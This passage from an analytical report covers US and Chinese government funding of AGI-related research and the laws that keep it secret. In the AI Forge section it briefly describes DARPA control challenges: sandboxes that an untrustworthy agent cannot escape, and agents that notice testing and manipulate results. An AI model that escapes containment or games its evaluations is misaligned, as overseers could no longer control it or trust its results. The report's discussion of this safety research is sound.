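DARPA was divided in this way even within one programme, Strategic Computing. In 1987 Jack Schwartz became director of the office that ran it. He rejected the idea that anyone could coordinate the development of something as complex as machine intelligence, and compared the plan to a swimmer fighting the current. Money continued to arrive under the programme's name, although its own manager did not accept its central idea. An outsider would have needed to know both the budget and Schwartz's views to see this division.

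There was a larger disagreement over the programme that replaced it. Several agencies wanted a national effort in high-performance computing, but the president's budget director and his chief economic adviser opposed it because they thought government should not steer industry. In autumn 1990, before the White House had agreed, Congress gave DARPA money for its part, and DARPA used more than $17 million of it on 41 projects. The White House then accepted the programme and asked for $638 million for the following budget year. The dispute was about the role of the state and hardly about what computers could do. Officials who disagree about funding AI research today may likewise agree about AGI but disagree about something else.

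The current American government has at least the conditions for such a split, since Congress ordered the Pentagon to prepare for AGI while the White House's AI adviser was mocking "Doomer narratives". That the split explains the funding is an inference from who said what. The explanation would fail in cases where the same official expressed the doubt and approved the money, or where a central budget office had compared the doubt with the funding and accepted both.

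### Doubt that serves a purpose

The remaining explanation is that officials privately expect AGI sooner than they admit. They might hide this expectation to weaken the case for regulation, or to persuade a rival that there is no race to join.

Records from the 1980s show the opposite kind of insincerity. DARPA needed new money from Congress, so its leaders had a reason to make machine intelligence sound nearer and more certain than Kahn thought anyone could know. The incentives may have changed. Private companies now pay for most frontier models, so officials have less need to make promises to raise money, and predictions of imminent AGI could lead to demands for controls that officials do not want. It is therefore plausible that officials feign doubt, but this is a guess about their motives, and no document supports it.

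Recent American statements are weak evidence that officials call AGI distant to resist regulation or calm rivals. Sacks and Trump may well find it easier to resist regulation after dismissing warnings about AI, but they did not dismiss them by calling AGI distant. Trump's boasts about an American lead are also unlikely to calm a rival. Visible spending undermines reassurances too, because rivals can read the budget.

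People sincerely believe many convenient things, so a doubt can be both convenient and sincere. An internal forecast with an earlier date than the one officials gave in public would be evidence of insincerity. Officials would seem more sincere if they said the same thing in private, or acted on their doubts against their own interests. Schwartz did the latter when he stopped putting more money into expert systems because he did not believe they would achieve their goals.

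## Which laws and contracts keep such research from view?

Several American rules can each hide part of the research toward AGI, but no single law makes all of it secret. Which rule applies depends on who pays for the work, who owns the result and what the work is about. To see how the rules fit together, suppose that a university team finds a way to use a tenth of the usual compute to train AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own.

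### The open grant

A team with a basic research grant from the Pentagon may publish what it finds under National Security Decision Directive 189, which President Reagan issued in September 1985. The directive covers fundamental research, meaning basic and applied research in science and engineering whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share. The products of this research are to stay unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security requires control, the funding agency must classify the work. It can't restrict what the team reports about unclassified research unless a statute provides otherwise.

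The directive still holds. Mayer Brown's *Fundamental Research, National Security, and the Quiet Shift Facing Universities* (2026), a law firm's briefing, calls it "still-current". The Pentagon reaffirmed it in guidance released in August 2025, according to COGR (2025), an association of research institutions. Officials presume that research is fundamental if it is funded from the basic research budget, or if it is funded from the applied research budget and done on a campus.

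US export controls can require a licence to share sensitive technology with a foreign national, even inside the United States, but they exempt the results of fundamental research that the researchers intend to publish. A foreign doctoral student can therefore join such a project without a licence. According to Mayer Brown, the exemption applies only if the researchers have not accepted restrictions for commercial or security reasons. A team would lose it by giving a sponsor a veto over its papers.

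Congress has put pressure on the directive by restricting whom researchers can work with. The defence authorisation act for 2025 bars Pentagon funding for universities that do fundamental research with foreign institutions on a Pentagon list, and the next year's act extended the limits, according to the Association of American Universities (AAU). These rules still leave the team free to publish.

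The label "controlled unclassified information", which agencies use to restrict material without classifying it, is a greater threat to publication. The National Academies write that it has made the boundary between open and restricted research less clear. Contract officers could undo much of the directive without a repeal by applying the label widely to campus work.

The directive doesn't oblige companies to publish anything, because its definition excludes proprietary research. It therefore has little effect on the private laboratories that build most frontier models.

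### The patent application

Suppose the university applies for a patent before the team publishes. The Patent and Trademark Office screens applications and sends any that might affect national security to defence agencies. If an agency head decides that disclosure would be harmful, the office imposes a secrecy order under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951. It then withholds the patent, and the applicant may not disclose the invention except as the order allows. The Federation of American Scientists' archive *Invention Secrecy* notes that an order can apply even to an invention that a private person or company made and owns without government support.

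A notice in the Federal Register (2026) describes three types of secrecy order. One permits wide use of the technical data but forbids disclosures that would amount to an illegal export. Another treats the data like other classified material. The third, a general order, covers the remaining cases. Each order lasts up to a year, but an agency can keep renewing it by giving notice that the national interest still requires secrecy.

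The university could petition the patent office to lift the order. Steve Hansen, a patent attorney, says in a video that an appeal also stays inside the office and that a court can't lift the order (Hansen, 2026, in *Your patent sucks*). He gives the penalty for disclosure as a $10,000 fine and two years in prison, and says the owner can seek compensation. Compensation is hard to win for an invention that never reached the market, because the owner can't easily show what it would have earned. Two inventors who sued the Air Force settled in 2015 for $63,000.

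Hansen puts the latest count at 6,543 secrecy orders in effect, and reports 18 orders in fiscal year 2025 on private inventors whose work had no government involvement. He names no source, but his total is close to the previous year's official total of 6,471, listed in the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*. The same official table shows that new orders rose from 45 in fiscal year 2020 to 356 in 2024. The Navy sponsored 168 of the 2024 orders and the Air Force 113. Only 94 were the type used for classified material, while 145 were export-control orders.

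The increase is poor evidence of growing secrecy around AI. The table doesn't list the subjects of the inventions, and the Federation of American Scientists (2018) noted that the government had not released its current criteria for issuing orders.

AI developers also have reasons to avoid the patent system. *From Patents to Privacy* (Wright, 2025) reports that training data, model architecture, tuning methods and knowledge of failed approaches are often unpatentable under current law. A company can protect them as trade secrets for as long as it keeps them confidential. This requires no application, so the patent office has nothing to screen. A secrecy order would also do little good if the university team had already posted its paper online.

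### Classification of the military version

In the example, no agency asks for a secrecy order. A company licenses the method, hires two of the researchers and agrees to adapt it for planning military operations. An official can then classify part of the work under Executive Order 13526, which President Obama issued in 2009.

To classify information for the first time, an official must hold "original classification authority". The information must belong to the government, be under its control, or come from work done by or for it. It must also fit a listed category, such as scientific or technological matters relating to national security. The official must be able to describe the damage that disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause. That damage determines the level: Confidential for damage, Secret for serious damage and Top Secret for exceptionally grave damage.

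The official who classifies the research sets a date or event that ends the secrecy. The default is ten years and the usual maximum is 25, after which the information is automatically declassified unless an exemption applies. Until then, a reader must hold a clearance, sign a nondisclosure agreement and need the information for official work.

Under the same order, officials may not classify basic scientific research that has no clear relation to national security, or a model that a company built for itself with its own money. In the example, the military version and its test results could be Secret while the university's original paper stays on the internet.

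Presidents can change most of these rules without Congress. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* says that executive orders govern almost the whole classification system, with nuclear weapons information the main exception. A president can also authorise early release. In *Trump says Pulte can declassify ‘whatever’ he wants*, DiMolfetta (2026) reports that Trump offered one of his officials broad discretion to declassify, and that this raised fears of exposing intelligence secrets.

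Once an official has classified something, anyone who repeats it in a new document must mark that document too. This is called derivative classification, and it accounts for nearly all classification decisions. The last government-wide count, for 2017, was 58,501 original decisions and 49 million derivative ones, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute. In the example, a single decision that the planner's accuracy is Secret would apply to every later report, slide and email that includes the figure.

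### Special access programmes

The secretary of defence or the deputy secretary can create a special access programme after finding that the threat to the information is exceptional and that normal safeguards, even those for Top Secret material, would not suffice. The heads of a few other departments, the director of national intelligence and their deputies have the same power. Each person needs specific approval for the programme as well as a clearance. The programme has no fixed end date, but the executive order requires a yearly review.

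If the programme is acknowledged, the Pentagon may admit that it is developing an AI planner but keep the details secret. If it is unacknowledged, people with access are not allowed to confirm to outsiders that it exists, and its funding may sit in a classified part of the budget or under a title that reveals nothing. A waived programme is an unacknowledged one that the defence secretary has exempted from the normal reports to Congress, so only a few senior committee members hear of it.

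These rules could hide the existence of an entire AGI project, which ordinary classification often does not do. The legal power is documented, but no public document shows that anyone has used it for research toward AGI, so any claim that someone has is a guess.

### Why AI is not "born secret"

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a category of secret information called Restricted Data, which the current Act, passed in 1954, kept. The category covers the design, manufacture and use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material such as plutonium, and the use of that material to produce energy. Information in the category is secret from the moment someone creates it, before any official has reviewed it, even if its creator is a private citizen working alone. It stays secret indefinitely unless the Department of Energy, in some cases together with the Pentagon, removes it from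 the category.

The rule does not cover AI, because the Act defines Restricted Data by its nuclear subject matter. A better way to train agents is not Restricted Data, however powerful the agents become. A model's description of a working nuclear bomb might well be, since the definition doesn't depend on who or what produced the information. This is an inference from the Act's wording, and even if it is correct, only the description would be secret, not the training method.

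Only Congress could extend the rule to AI. A president could not extend it by changing the classification order, which covers only information that the government owns or controls or that others produce for it. Congress would have to define which knowledge about AI is secret, such as methods for training models with more than a certain amount of compute. This would be much harder than in 1946, when the government held most knowledge of bomb design. AI methods appear in papers and code around the world, and a researcher who rediscovered a secret method could commit a crime by publishing it.

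Such a law would probably face a free-speech challenge under the First Amendment. In 1979 the government won a temporary injunction against *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned to print an article on how the hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after others published similar information, so no higher court decided whether the rule is constitutional. The Federation of American Scientists (2013) thought secrecy orders on private inventors might be especially vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge, but found no sign that anyone had brought one.

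### Agreements, exemptions and inventories

The government can also keep much of the company's work from view without classifying it. The Pentagon might pay for the planner through an "other transaction" agreement, which is exempt from most procurement rules. Congress allowed these agreements partly to attract companies that would not accept a standard government contract. The two sides can negotiate who owns the data and code, and the company avoids many of the accounting requirements that would create records outsiders could find.

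The agreement itself is not secret, but for five years the law lets the Pentagon withhold from freedom of information requests the company's proposal and any business plans and technical information the company submitted in confidence. Government auditors can generally examine the records of prototype agreements worth more than $5 million.

A journalist could still request the agreement under the Freedom of Information Act, which covers records that federal agencies hold. The agency could remove the military uses under the exemption for classified information, and the training method under the exemption for trade secrets and confidential business information. Since a 2019 Supreme Court ruling, an agency that withholds business information no longer has to show that releasing it would cause substantial competitive harm. The agency usually has to show only that the company keeps the information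 private and provided it on the understanding that the agency would do the same.

The journalist might receive the price, the dates and several blacked-out pages. If the programme were unacknowledged, the agency could refuse to confirm or deny that it had any records. The journalist could sue, and a judge could read the records in private, though judges usually defer to agencies on national security. The Act doesn't cover training logs that only the company holds. The British Parliament went further and exempted the country's Advanced Research and Invention Agency from freedom of information law entirely.

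Trump's June 2026 executive order on frontier models also keeps the public from finding out how the government judges commercial models. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, reports that agencies must develop a classified process for testing the models' cyber abilities and for setting the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The National Security Agency, which handles electronic intelligence, decides which models qualify. Companies take part voluntarily, and CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order* reports that nondisclosure requirements apply to the government's access and testing. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, reports that the framework was still unpublished in mid-October.

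Published lists of government AI have a similar gap. Most federal agencies must publish a yearly inventory of how they use AI, but the White House budget office's 2025 instructions exempt the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies. The instructions also exclude AI in national security systems, such as those used for intelligence, military command or classified information. Civilian agencies run such systems too. Akin's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026) describes a June 2026 memorandum on the cybersecurity of these systems, and its scope includes those run by civilian agencies. The company's planner would therefore not appear in any inventory, even if the Pentagon had announced it publicly.

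### How much secrecy is unnecessary?

The Pentagon itself says that it classifies too much. In August 2026 the Air Force asked companies for ideas to replace its manual classification process. *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026) summarises the notice, in which the Air Force says that hundreds of officials with original classification authority work with outdated programs. The Air Force blames these programs for high error rates and "frequent over-classification", and puts the backlog of paper records at roughly 140 million pages. One reviewer clearing 500 pages a day, 250 days a year, would need 1,120 years to get through it.

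On 5 October Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered a pilot of the Automated Classification Management Environment (ACME), a set of AI tools the Air Force had developed. ExecutiveGov reports that a limited version must be running within 180 days, by early April 2027. If the pilot succeeds, ACME will become the department's "single, digital authoritative reference" for original classification decisions. On 24 November Federal News Network's *DoD rolls out new system to improve classified information handling* (2026) described the system as a response to a growing volume of classified material.

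These figures don't measure how much of the secrecy is unnecessary. The backlog includes pages that should stay secret, and the word "frequent" in the notice is not a measurement. There is also no current total to compare them with, because the government stopped publishing its overall count after 2017. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute, the agencies' data were too inconsistent to use.

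Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told Lawrence that automation could help correct wrong labels but might also release sensitive information without anyone noticing. He added that an adversary can sometimes work out a secret by combining documents that are harmless on their own. The Pentagon did not immediately say which AI models the pilot would use.

Frequent overclassification also makes a secrecy marking weak evidence of what a project has achieved. Officials might mark the hypothetical planner Secret because it works far better than anyone outside knows, or because an old guide tells them to mark all planning software that way. An outsider who knew only that the project was classified could not tell which reason applied.

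## What does the United States fund, and what does it disclose?

The US government publishes a lot about the AI research it pays for, but AGI is not the stated goal of its main programmes. How much it discloses depends largely on who does the work. University researchers can usually publish. National laboratories do both open science and weapons research, and companies that sell to the Pentagon do not publish most of their methods.

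Universities do the most open work. The National Science Foundation (NSF), the main federal funder of basic science outside medicine, supports a network of university-led AI institutes. The institutes do the kind of fundamental research that Reagan's 1985 directive protects. Outsiders can read their papers and see roughly what the money bought, although they will not learn about failed attempts that nobody wrote up.

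### AI Forge

In June 2026, the National Science Foundation and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, announced AI Forge, a programme that pays university teams to work on AI problems of interest to the military and intelligence agencies. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government office that works with AI developers, is their partner in the programme.

The research agenda came out of a workshop in January 2026. According to *AI Forge*, the DARPA report that sets out the agenda, eight frontier AI companies attended, along with the chief AI officers of more than fifteen defence and intelligence agencies. DARPA does not name the companies.

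The report contains 15 research challenges, five in each of three fields. Interpretability researchers try to find out why a model behaves as it does. Control researchers try to keep a system doing what its operators intend, and researchers in adversarial robustness try to keep it working when someone attacks it.

One control challenge is to build a sandbox, a closed computing environment that an AI agent cannot escape. DARPA wants researchers to assume that the agent may be untrustworthy. If the agent works with data at several classification levels, the sandbox should also stop it from leaking secrets between levels. Another control challenge is to predict how an agent will perform in the field, which is hard because a capable agent may notice that it is being tested and manipulate the result. One interpretability challenge is how people could check the work of AI systems that do scientific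 research better than human experts.

DARPA does not use the term AGI in the report, and most of the challenges concern supervising AI rather than making it more capable. But the two aims overlap. One robustness challenge is to make continual learning secure, so that a system can safely keep learning from new data while it is in use. DARPA holds that the military benefits of continual learning outweigh the risks. A system that could learn safely during use would be harder to corrupt, and also closer to AGI than a model that stops learning when its training ends.

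DARPA argues that public money is needed because companies neglect these problems, since solving them brings no immediate commercial return. This argument is more convincing for battlefield attacks and classified networks than for interpretability, because several frontier companies have their own interpretability research teams.

The programme is small. In *AI Forge Program* (2026), a request for information from universities, DARPA expected to pay $750,000 to $3 million, or more, for a project lasting up to a year. GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, the website of the forum that connects the participants, gives a first-round cap of $1.5 million per project, excluding the cost of compute. The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Executes White House Strategy for a New Golden Age* reprints an October 2026 press release from the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of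 War. The release puts AI Forge at $40 million, enough for 26 projects at the first-round cap if none of it went to compute or administration.

Riverside Research, a nonprofit, administers the forum. Teams should release their results under permissive open-source licences. Lead researchers must be US citizens or permanent residents, and foreign team members need approval. These restrictions apply mainly to who does the research, since anyone, including developers in China, can use the code once a team releases it.

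Other parts of the programme are less open. Nearly 130 universities answered the request for information, and DARPA said it would share their answers with government officials and representatives of frontier companies, but not with the public. The forum's list of government sponsors includes the Army, the Navy, Cyber Command, the intelligence agencies' research funder, and an entry that reads only "IC", the usual abbreviation for the intelligence community.

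On a public form, DARPA asked each university whether it could support classified research. The question does not establish that DARPA has already planned a classified branch of AI Forge. The forum had little research to keep secret as of August 2026, when its website listed 129 participating institutions but no active projects or published results.

The companies may benefit as much as the government. DARPA tells frontier developers on its *AI Forge* programme page that joining will increase their "national security credibility" and give them access to the country's best university researchers. Public money would thus help solve problems that the developers face, even though they do not receive the grants.

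### The Genesis Mission

The Genesis Mission is much larger. Trump created it by executive order on 24 November 2025 to speed up scientific discovery with AI. The order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (White House, 2025), compares the effort in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. It does not mention AGI, though the comparison makes Genesis sound like the "AGI Manhattan Project" that some people have called for.

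The Department of Energy runs Genesis. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, provides general leadership and coordinates the other agencies. The department, which also maintains the country's nuclear warheads, is a natural choice because it owns 17 national laboratories and some of the world's most powerful supercomputers.

Genesis centres on the American Science and Security Platform, which is meant to combine supercomputers, cloud services and decades of federal scientific data. Researchers are to use it to train foundation models (large models that they can adapt to many tasks) for particular sciences. AI agents would then propose and evaluate designs, and robotic laboratories would run experiments. The results could go back into the models. The order gave the department 270 days, until 21 August 2026, to try to demonstrate a first working version of the platform on at least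 one scientific problem.

Most of these models would be narrow systems under Senator Rounds's definition, because each covers one field. The agents are harder to classify, because planning an experiment, running it and deciding what to try next takes more general ability than predicting the shape of a protein. An agent that could do this in chemistry might also be useful for AI research, and one of the Genesis challenges is to design better chips for AI computing. It is therefore reasonable to describe Genesis as research toward AGI based on its likely effects, but the order does not support the claim that AGI is the programme's purpose.

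The names of U.S. government projects don't show whether they are research toward artificial general intelligence. In October 2026 the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) listed 12 new awards using the government's new term, "Super Intelligence." One is a "Super Intelligence" platform for managing underground reservoirs of geothermal energy. Another will use Super Intelligence to design more efficient ways of extracting rare-earth elements.

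#### How much money?

The published sums for Genesis cover different things. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Advances Investments in AI for Science* (2025) announced more than $320 million in December 2025, partly to begin building the platform. The following July, the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) gave that larger figure for the whole government. It covers commitments from more than 15 agencies, which are contributing data and research facilities as well as grants.

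The Pentagon expects to provide more than $200 million for AI research in fiscal year 2026 and more than $1.3 billion in 2027, according to MyChesCo's *Department of War Commits $1.5 Billion to AI Research Initiative*. If the White House counted all of this in its total, the Pentagon's share is about 30 percent. The budget for one Pentagon project, a computing system for biosecurity research developed with Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, is due to rise from $30 million in 2026 to $150 million in 2027.

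The 12 awards of October 2026 total $159 million and bring the number of projects in the programme's first year to 297. UA.News' *US Department of Energy announces 12 AI grants worth $159 million*, which cites *Science News*, reports that the 12 projects last three years and that the department will spend a total of $434 million in the programme's first year. That total cannot include both the December investments and the October awards in full, since together they come to at least $479 million.

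One explanation is that the $434 million covers only the 297 project grants. In that case, the 285 smaller projects, most of which run for nine months, share $275 million, or a little under $1 million each, and the 12 larger ones average $13 million. This is an inference from the arithmetic, and the department may have counted differently.

Private companies are also contributing. *OpenAI, Anthropic и AMD вложат более $1 млрд в научную программу Трампа*, an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker AMD will together put more than $1 billion into Trump's science programme. It describes this as an attempt to make owners of chips and data centres pay more while the government cuts its research budgets. The article does not break the sum down by company. Companies often contribute to research in computing credits, which are worth less to a laboratory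 than the same amount in cash and may cost the company less than their listed price.

#### Weapons work and secrecy

Seven of the 26 scientific challenges on the Department of Energy's initial list concern nuclear weapons and national security, according to Scientific American's *Trump’s Genesis Mission puts AI to work on nuclear weapons*. Some are defensive, such as tracing radioactive material to its source or spotting signs of nuclear smuggling in satellite images. Others concern the American arsenal. AI would search the results of old weapons tests, many of them classified, and help warhead designers and producers work more closely together.

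The challenges that the White House announced in July extend further into weapons production. The Pentagon and the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department that maintains the warheads, plan to use AI agents to speed up the design, testing and certification of weapon components, both conventional and nuclear. The White House published this plan alongside challenges on childhood cancer and the electricity grid, so the public can learn that the weapons work exists but will probably never see the results.

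Herbert Lin, a security researcher at Stanford University, told *Scientific American* that nobody is proposing to let AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. He sees AI as another kind of computing, which engineers can use in every part of weapons work. Bahrad Sokhansanj of the Institute for Law and AI, who used to work at Livermore, pointed out that much of the other research has military uses too, since a particle accelerator can help physicists understand how particles behave inside a weapon. The military side of Genesis therefore extends beyond the seven challenges, but its size is hard to measure because most of physics has a possible military use.

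The executive order requires the Genesis platform to meet the classification rules that already apply to the data and the work, but it does not classify Genesis itself. The department must vet outside users and write policies on trade secrets and on who owns inventions, including those from experiments directed by AI. The same platform could thus hold open climate data, a company's private model and the results of nuclear tests, with different people allowed to see each.

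Every year the energy secretary must send the president a report on the platform's capabilities, users, scientific results and partnerships with companies. The first was due by 24 November 2026. The order does not require the government to publish these reports. The department's press releases name each of its large projects and the institution that leads it, but the department has little reason to announce that the platform is late or does not work.

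### The Pentagon's agreements with AI companies

The Pentagon also spends money on frontier AI as a customer, without running a research programme of its own. When it buys a finished model, the developer has already paid for the research. In December 2025, for example, it launched GenAI.mil, a website that gives its personnel access to commercial models, starting with a government version of Google's Gemini (War Department, 2025).

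Funding research differs from buying an existing product because the buyer pays for something that does not exist yet and can influence what the developer builds. The best-known Pentagon agreements fall between the two. On 14 July 2025, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each with a ceiling of $200 million. The companies were to develop "agentic AI workflows", in which AI agents carry out multi-step tasks.

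The four companies compete for individual orders under their agreements, according to Washington Technology's *Pentagon awards multiple companies $200M contracts for AI tools* (2025). A company that wins few orders could receive far less than its $200 million ceiling. People often add the four ceilings together and say that the Pentagon gave the companies $800 million, but that total is the most the Pentagon may spend. Determining what it has spent requires the orders.

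#### What The Intercept obtained

The public knew little more about the agreements until the news site The Intercept sued for them under the Freedom of Information Act. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages of contracts and amendments, many heavily blacked out.

The records show that, besides supplying software, the companies agreed to build prototypes for uses that include logistics, intelligence, automated decision-making and "warfighting". All four agreements also provide for the company and the Pentagon to share information with each other. Sophia Goodfriend, who studies military uses of AI at the University of Cambridge, told Biddle that this seemed to be the first time anyone had seen the extent of the collaboration set out explicitly.

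This is better evidence of research funding than the original announcement, because a prototype involves development work. It is still weak evidence of funding for AGI, because a company can adapt an existing model to plan supply routes without making it more intelligent. The money and the military data might help the company with its next general model, but the released pages do not show that they did.

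*The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) describes an updated version of OpenAI's contract, which caused an argument about what the Pentagon had bought. The contract asks for a model with "minimal refusal rates". Commercial models decline some requests, such as those for help with violence, and the Pentagon wanted one that would rarely do so.

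OpenAI says it never agreed to this. According to its spokesman, the document was an early Pentagon draft, OpenAI rejected the language, and the final contract leaves it out. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the documents it received is labeled a draft. A separate paper signed by both sides on 6 February 2026 shows that OpenAI accepted some version of the update.

The government's lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed contract. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew the confirmation and said the Pentagon needed more time to look into it. OpenAI's own account supports the claim that the Pentagon asked for a model that rarely refuses. It is still unclear whether OpenAI ever agreed to supply one, but publishing the signed contract would settle the question.

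The episode also shows the limits of freedom of information requests. The Intercept had to sue to get partial copies, which it received more than a year after the original agreements, and even then the government's lawyer could not reliably say which version was final. It received one contract covering OpenAI's work on classified networks, but in September 2026 it was still waiting for the other companies' equivalent contracts.

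#### Classified networks and the dispute with Anthropic

In early 2026 the Pentagon tried to expand the agreements to use the companies' models throughout its classified networks. Anthropic's models were already among the few available there, according to Financial Radars' *After Rift With Anthropic, DOD Signs With 7 New AI Firms*, which draws on *Wall Street Journal* reporting. The Pentagon and Anthropic fell out over whether the company could restrict the military's use of its models. Anthropic publicly objected to their use for mass surveillance of Americans and in fully autonomous weapons.

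Each side had a serious argument. If a company can forbid lawful uses of a model that the military depends on, its unelected executives gain a say in military operations. But the company knows the model's weaknesses better than the military does, and the law may permit uses for which the model is not reliable enough. Once the model is on a classified network, the company may have few ways to find out how the military uses it, so a restriction in the contract may be its last chance to prevent a use it considers dangerous.

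On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon signed agreements with seven companies to put their models on its classified networks. It left Anthropic out because of the dispute, according to *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* (Martin, 2026). Financial Radars lists the seven as OpenAI, Google, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia and the start-up Reflection AI. Martin lists SpaceX instead of xAI; Elon Musk controls both.

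The Pentagon disclosed these agreements itself, and outsiders know which companies are involved. But they cannot see the work done on the networks, including the tasks, the results and how the companies adapted their models. The announcement does not show whether the Pentagon is running the same models that the public uses or paying for the development of much more capable ones. The first is the simpler explanation, since the companies had those models ready to sell, but it is an inference.

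### The committee on AGI

Section 1535 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 required the secretary of defence to set up the Pentagon's AGI committee, called the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee, by 1 April 2026. The deputy secretary of defence and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead it. The other members are senior officers and officials, so the committee's advice is written by the same people who would have to act on it.

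The committee has to analyse which technologies could lead to AGI and how soon, and to assess what rival countries are doing. It also has to propose how the Pentagon should adopt and govern systems more advanced than today's, and how to limit their risks. To do this well, it would need some forecast of when AGI might arrive, because the right purchases and safeguards depend on the timing.

The Pentagon must report the findings to Congress by 31 January 2027. Congress did not say how much of the report must be public, so the Pentagon could comply by publishing a few pages of general principles and putting the forecast and the assessment of rivals in the classified annex.

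It is unclear whether the committee has met. A committee of this kind can do much of its work through staff and without announcing its meetings, so the lack of public news is weak evidence that it has done nothing. A missed reporting deadline would be much stronger evidence of a problem.

### What the published figures leave out

Adding up the headline figures for these programmes gives the wrong total. The figures are $5 billion for Genesis across the government, $1.5 billion for the Pentagon's part of it, $479 million for the Energy Department's two announcements, up to $800 million for the four company agreements, and $40 million for AI Forge. Their sum, about $7.8 billion, probably counts both the Pentagon's and the Energy Department's Genesis money twice. It also counts the $800 million ceiling as spending and mixes one-year budgets with three-year grants.

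Even a careful total would include AI work unrelated to AGI, such as models of geothermal reservoirs, and would leave out AI work at the intelligence agencies, which publish their overall budgets but not what they spend on AI. Secret programmes can also share public budget lines, as insiders said of Strategic Computing, so a published figure may be too high or too low even for the named programme.

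A count of grants alone would also leave out spending on computing. The $1.5 million cap in AI Forge covers salaries, travel and overheads, but cloud computing is extra. For research on frontier models, computing may cost more than staff.

Government shareholdings would not appear in a research budget either. In August 2025 the government agreed to take a stake of about 10 percent in the chipmaker Intel, paying largely with grants it had already promised. A similar stake in a frontier AI company would give the company public money and the government some influence over it, without creating a research programme that outsiders could look up.

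The table lists the public figures alongside what is undisclosed. A "no" in the third column means that the programme's stated purpose does not include AGI, but its work may still contribute to AGI.

| Programme | Published sum | AGI named? | What is hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSF's AI institutes | Varies by institute | No | Little beyond unpublished work |
| AI Forge | $40 million; first projects capped at $1.5 million each, without compute | No | The names of the eight companies at the workshop; the universities' responses |
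| Genesis Mission, whole government | More than $5 billion in commitments | No | Classified data and weapons results; the yearly report, unless the government chooses to publish it |
| Genesis awards of October 2026 | $159 million for 12 projects | No, though the announcement uses "Super Intelligence" | Private data and any trade secrets of company partners |
| Pentagon agreements of July 2025 | Up to $200 million for each of four companies | No | Large parts of the contracts, and most of what the companies built |
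| Classified-network agreements of May 2026 | No reliable total | No | Tasks, results and changes to the models |
| Section 1535 committee | No research funding | Yes | Anything the Pentagon puts in the classified annex |

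## What does China fund, and how much can outsiders see?

China's government funds AI research through national science programmes, state laboratories, city governments, investment funds and subsidised computing. It names general AI as a goal more readily than the US government does. Nobody outside the Chinese government has a reliable total for its spending, so researchers abroad estimate it from budgets, grant data and military tenders. Some of the databases they need have become harder to access.

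### How the money reaches researchers

In 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) gives the plan's funding formula as "1 + N". The "1" was a new national megaproject for the basic theory of AI and for technologies that many applications share. The "N" were other national programmes that would support AI alongside their existing work. They included the National Key Research and Development Plan, the National Natural Science Foundation (which was to pay for cross-disciplinary work and "free exploration") and projects on brain science, quantum computing and robotics.

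This arrangement spreads AI money across many budget headings. A brain science grant might fund research toward AGI, while a grant labelled "AI" might pay for software that inspects factory parts. Counting only the megaproject's budget would therefore miss much of the spending.

State money matters most in basic research. Luong (2024) testified to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, that the Chinese government funds most of the country's basic AI research. Murphy wrote in the DigiChina forum that, compared with the United States, many more of China's scientific breakthroughs come from state-run universities and institutes than from company laboratories. The Five-Year Plan for 2026–2030 gives the leading role to national laboratories, which are to take on large "mission-driven" tasks with support from smaller national key laboratories. In Euclera's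 translation, the planners also promise longer grants for basic research and more tolerance of failure. Those terms would suit research toward AGI, but they apply to every science.

Cities add their own support. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025), a study of Chinese industrial policy for AI, reports that local governments, including those of Shanghai and Shenzhen, have set up state-backed AI laboratories and pilot zones. Enikos (2026), a Greek news site summarising a *New York Times* article, describes a technology park outside Beijing where the city offers companies free computing worth tens of millions of dollars. The park's showroom displays brain implants and chips designed for nuclear missiles, so not every project with a military purpose is secret.

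Guidance funds are state-backed venture capital funds that buy shares in companies instead of giving them grants. The companies may spend the money on research, salaries or advertising. RAND mentions one such fund of $8.2 billion for AI start-ups. State banks also lend. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society Policy Institute writes in the DigiChina forum that loans to small and medium technology firms had reached 3.63 trillion yuan, roughly $500 billion, by the end of 2025. That total covers every kind of technology, and the firms have to repay it.

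The government also subsidises computing. *Navigating the AI-Energy Nexus with Geopolitical Insight* (2025) puts direct state investment in eight national computing clusters at more than $6.1 billion by mid-2024, with another $28 billion attracted from other sources. Some of that $28 billion may also be public money, since state-owned telecoms companies joined the scheme early. Under the new Five-Year Plan, the government can also buy computing services or lease capacity for others to use.

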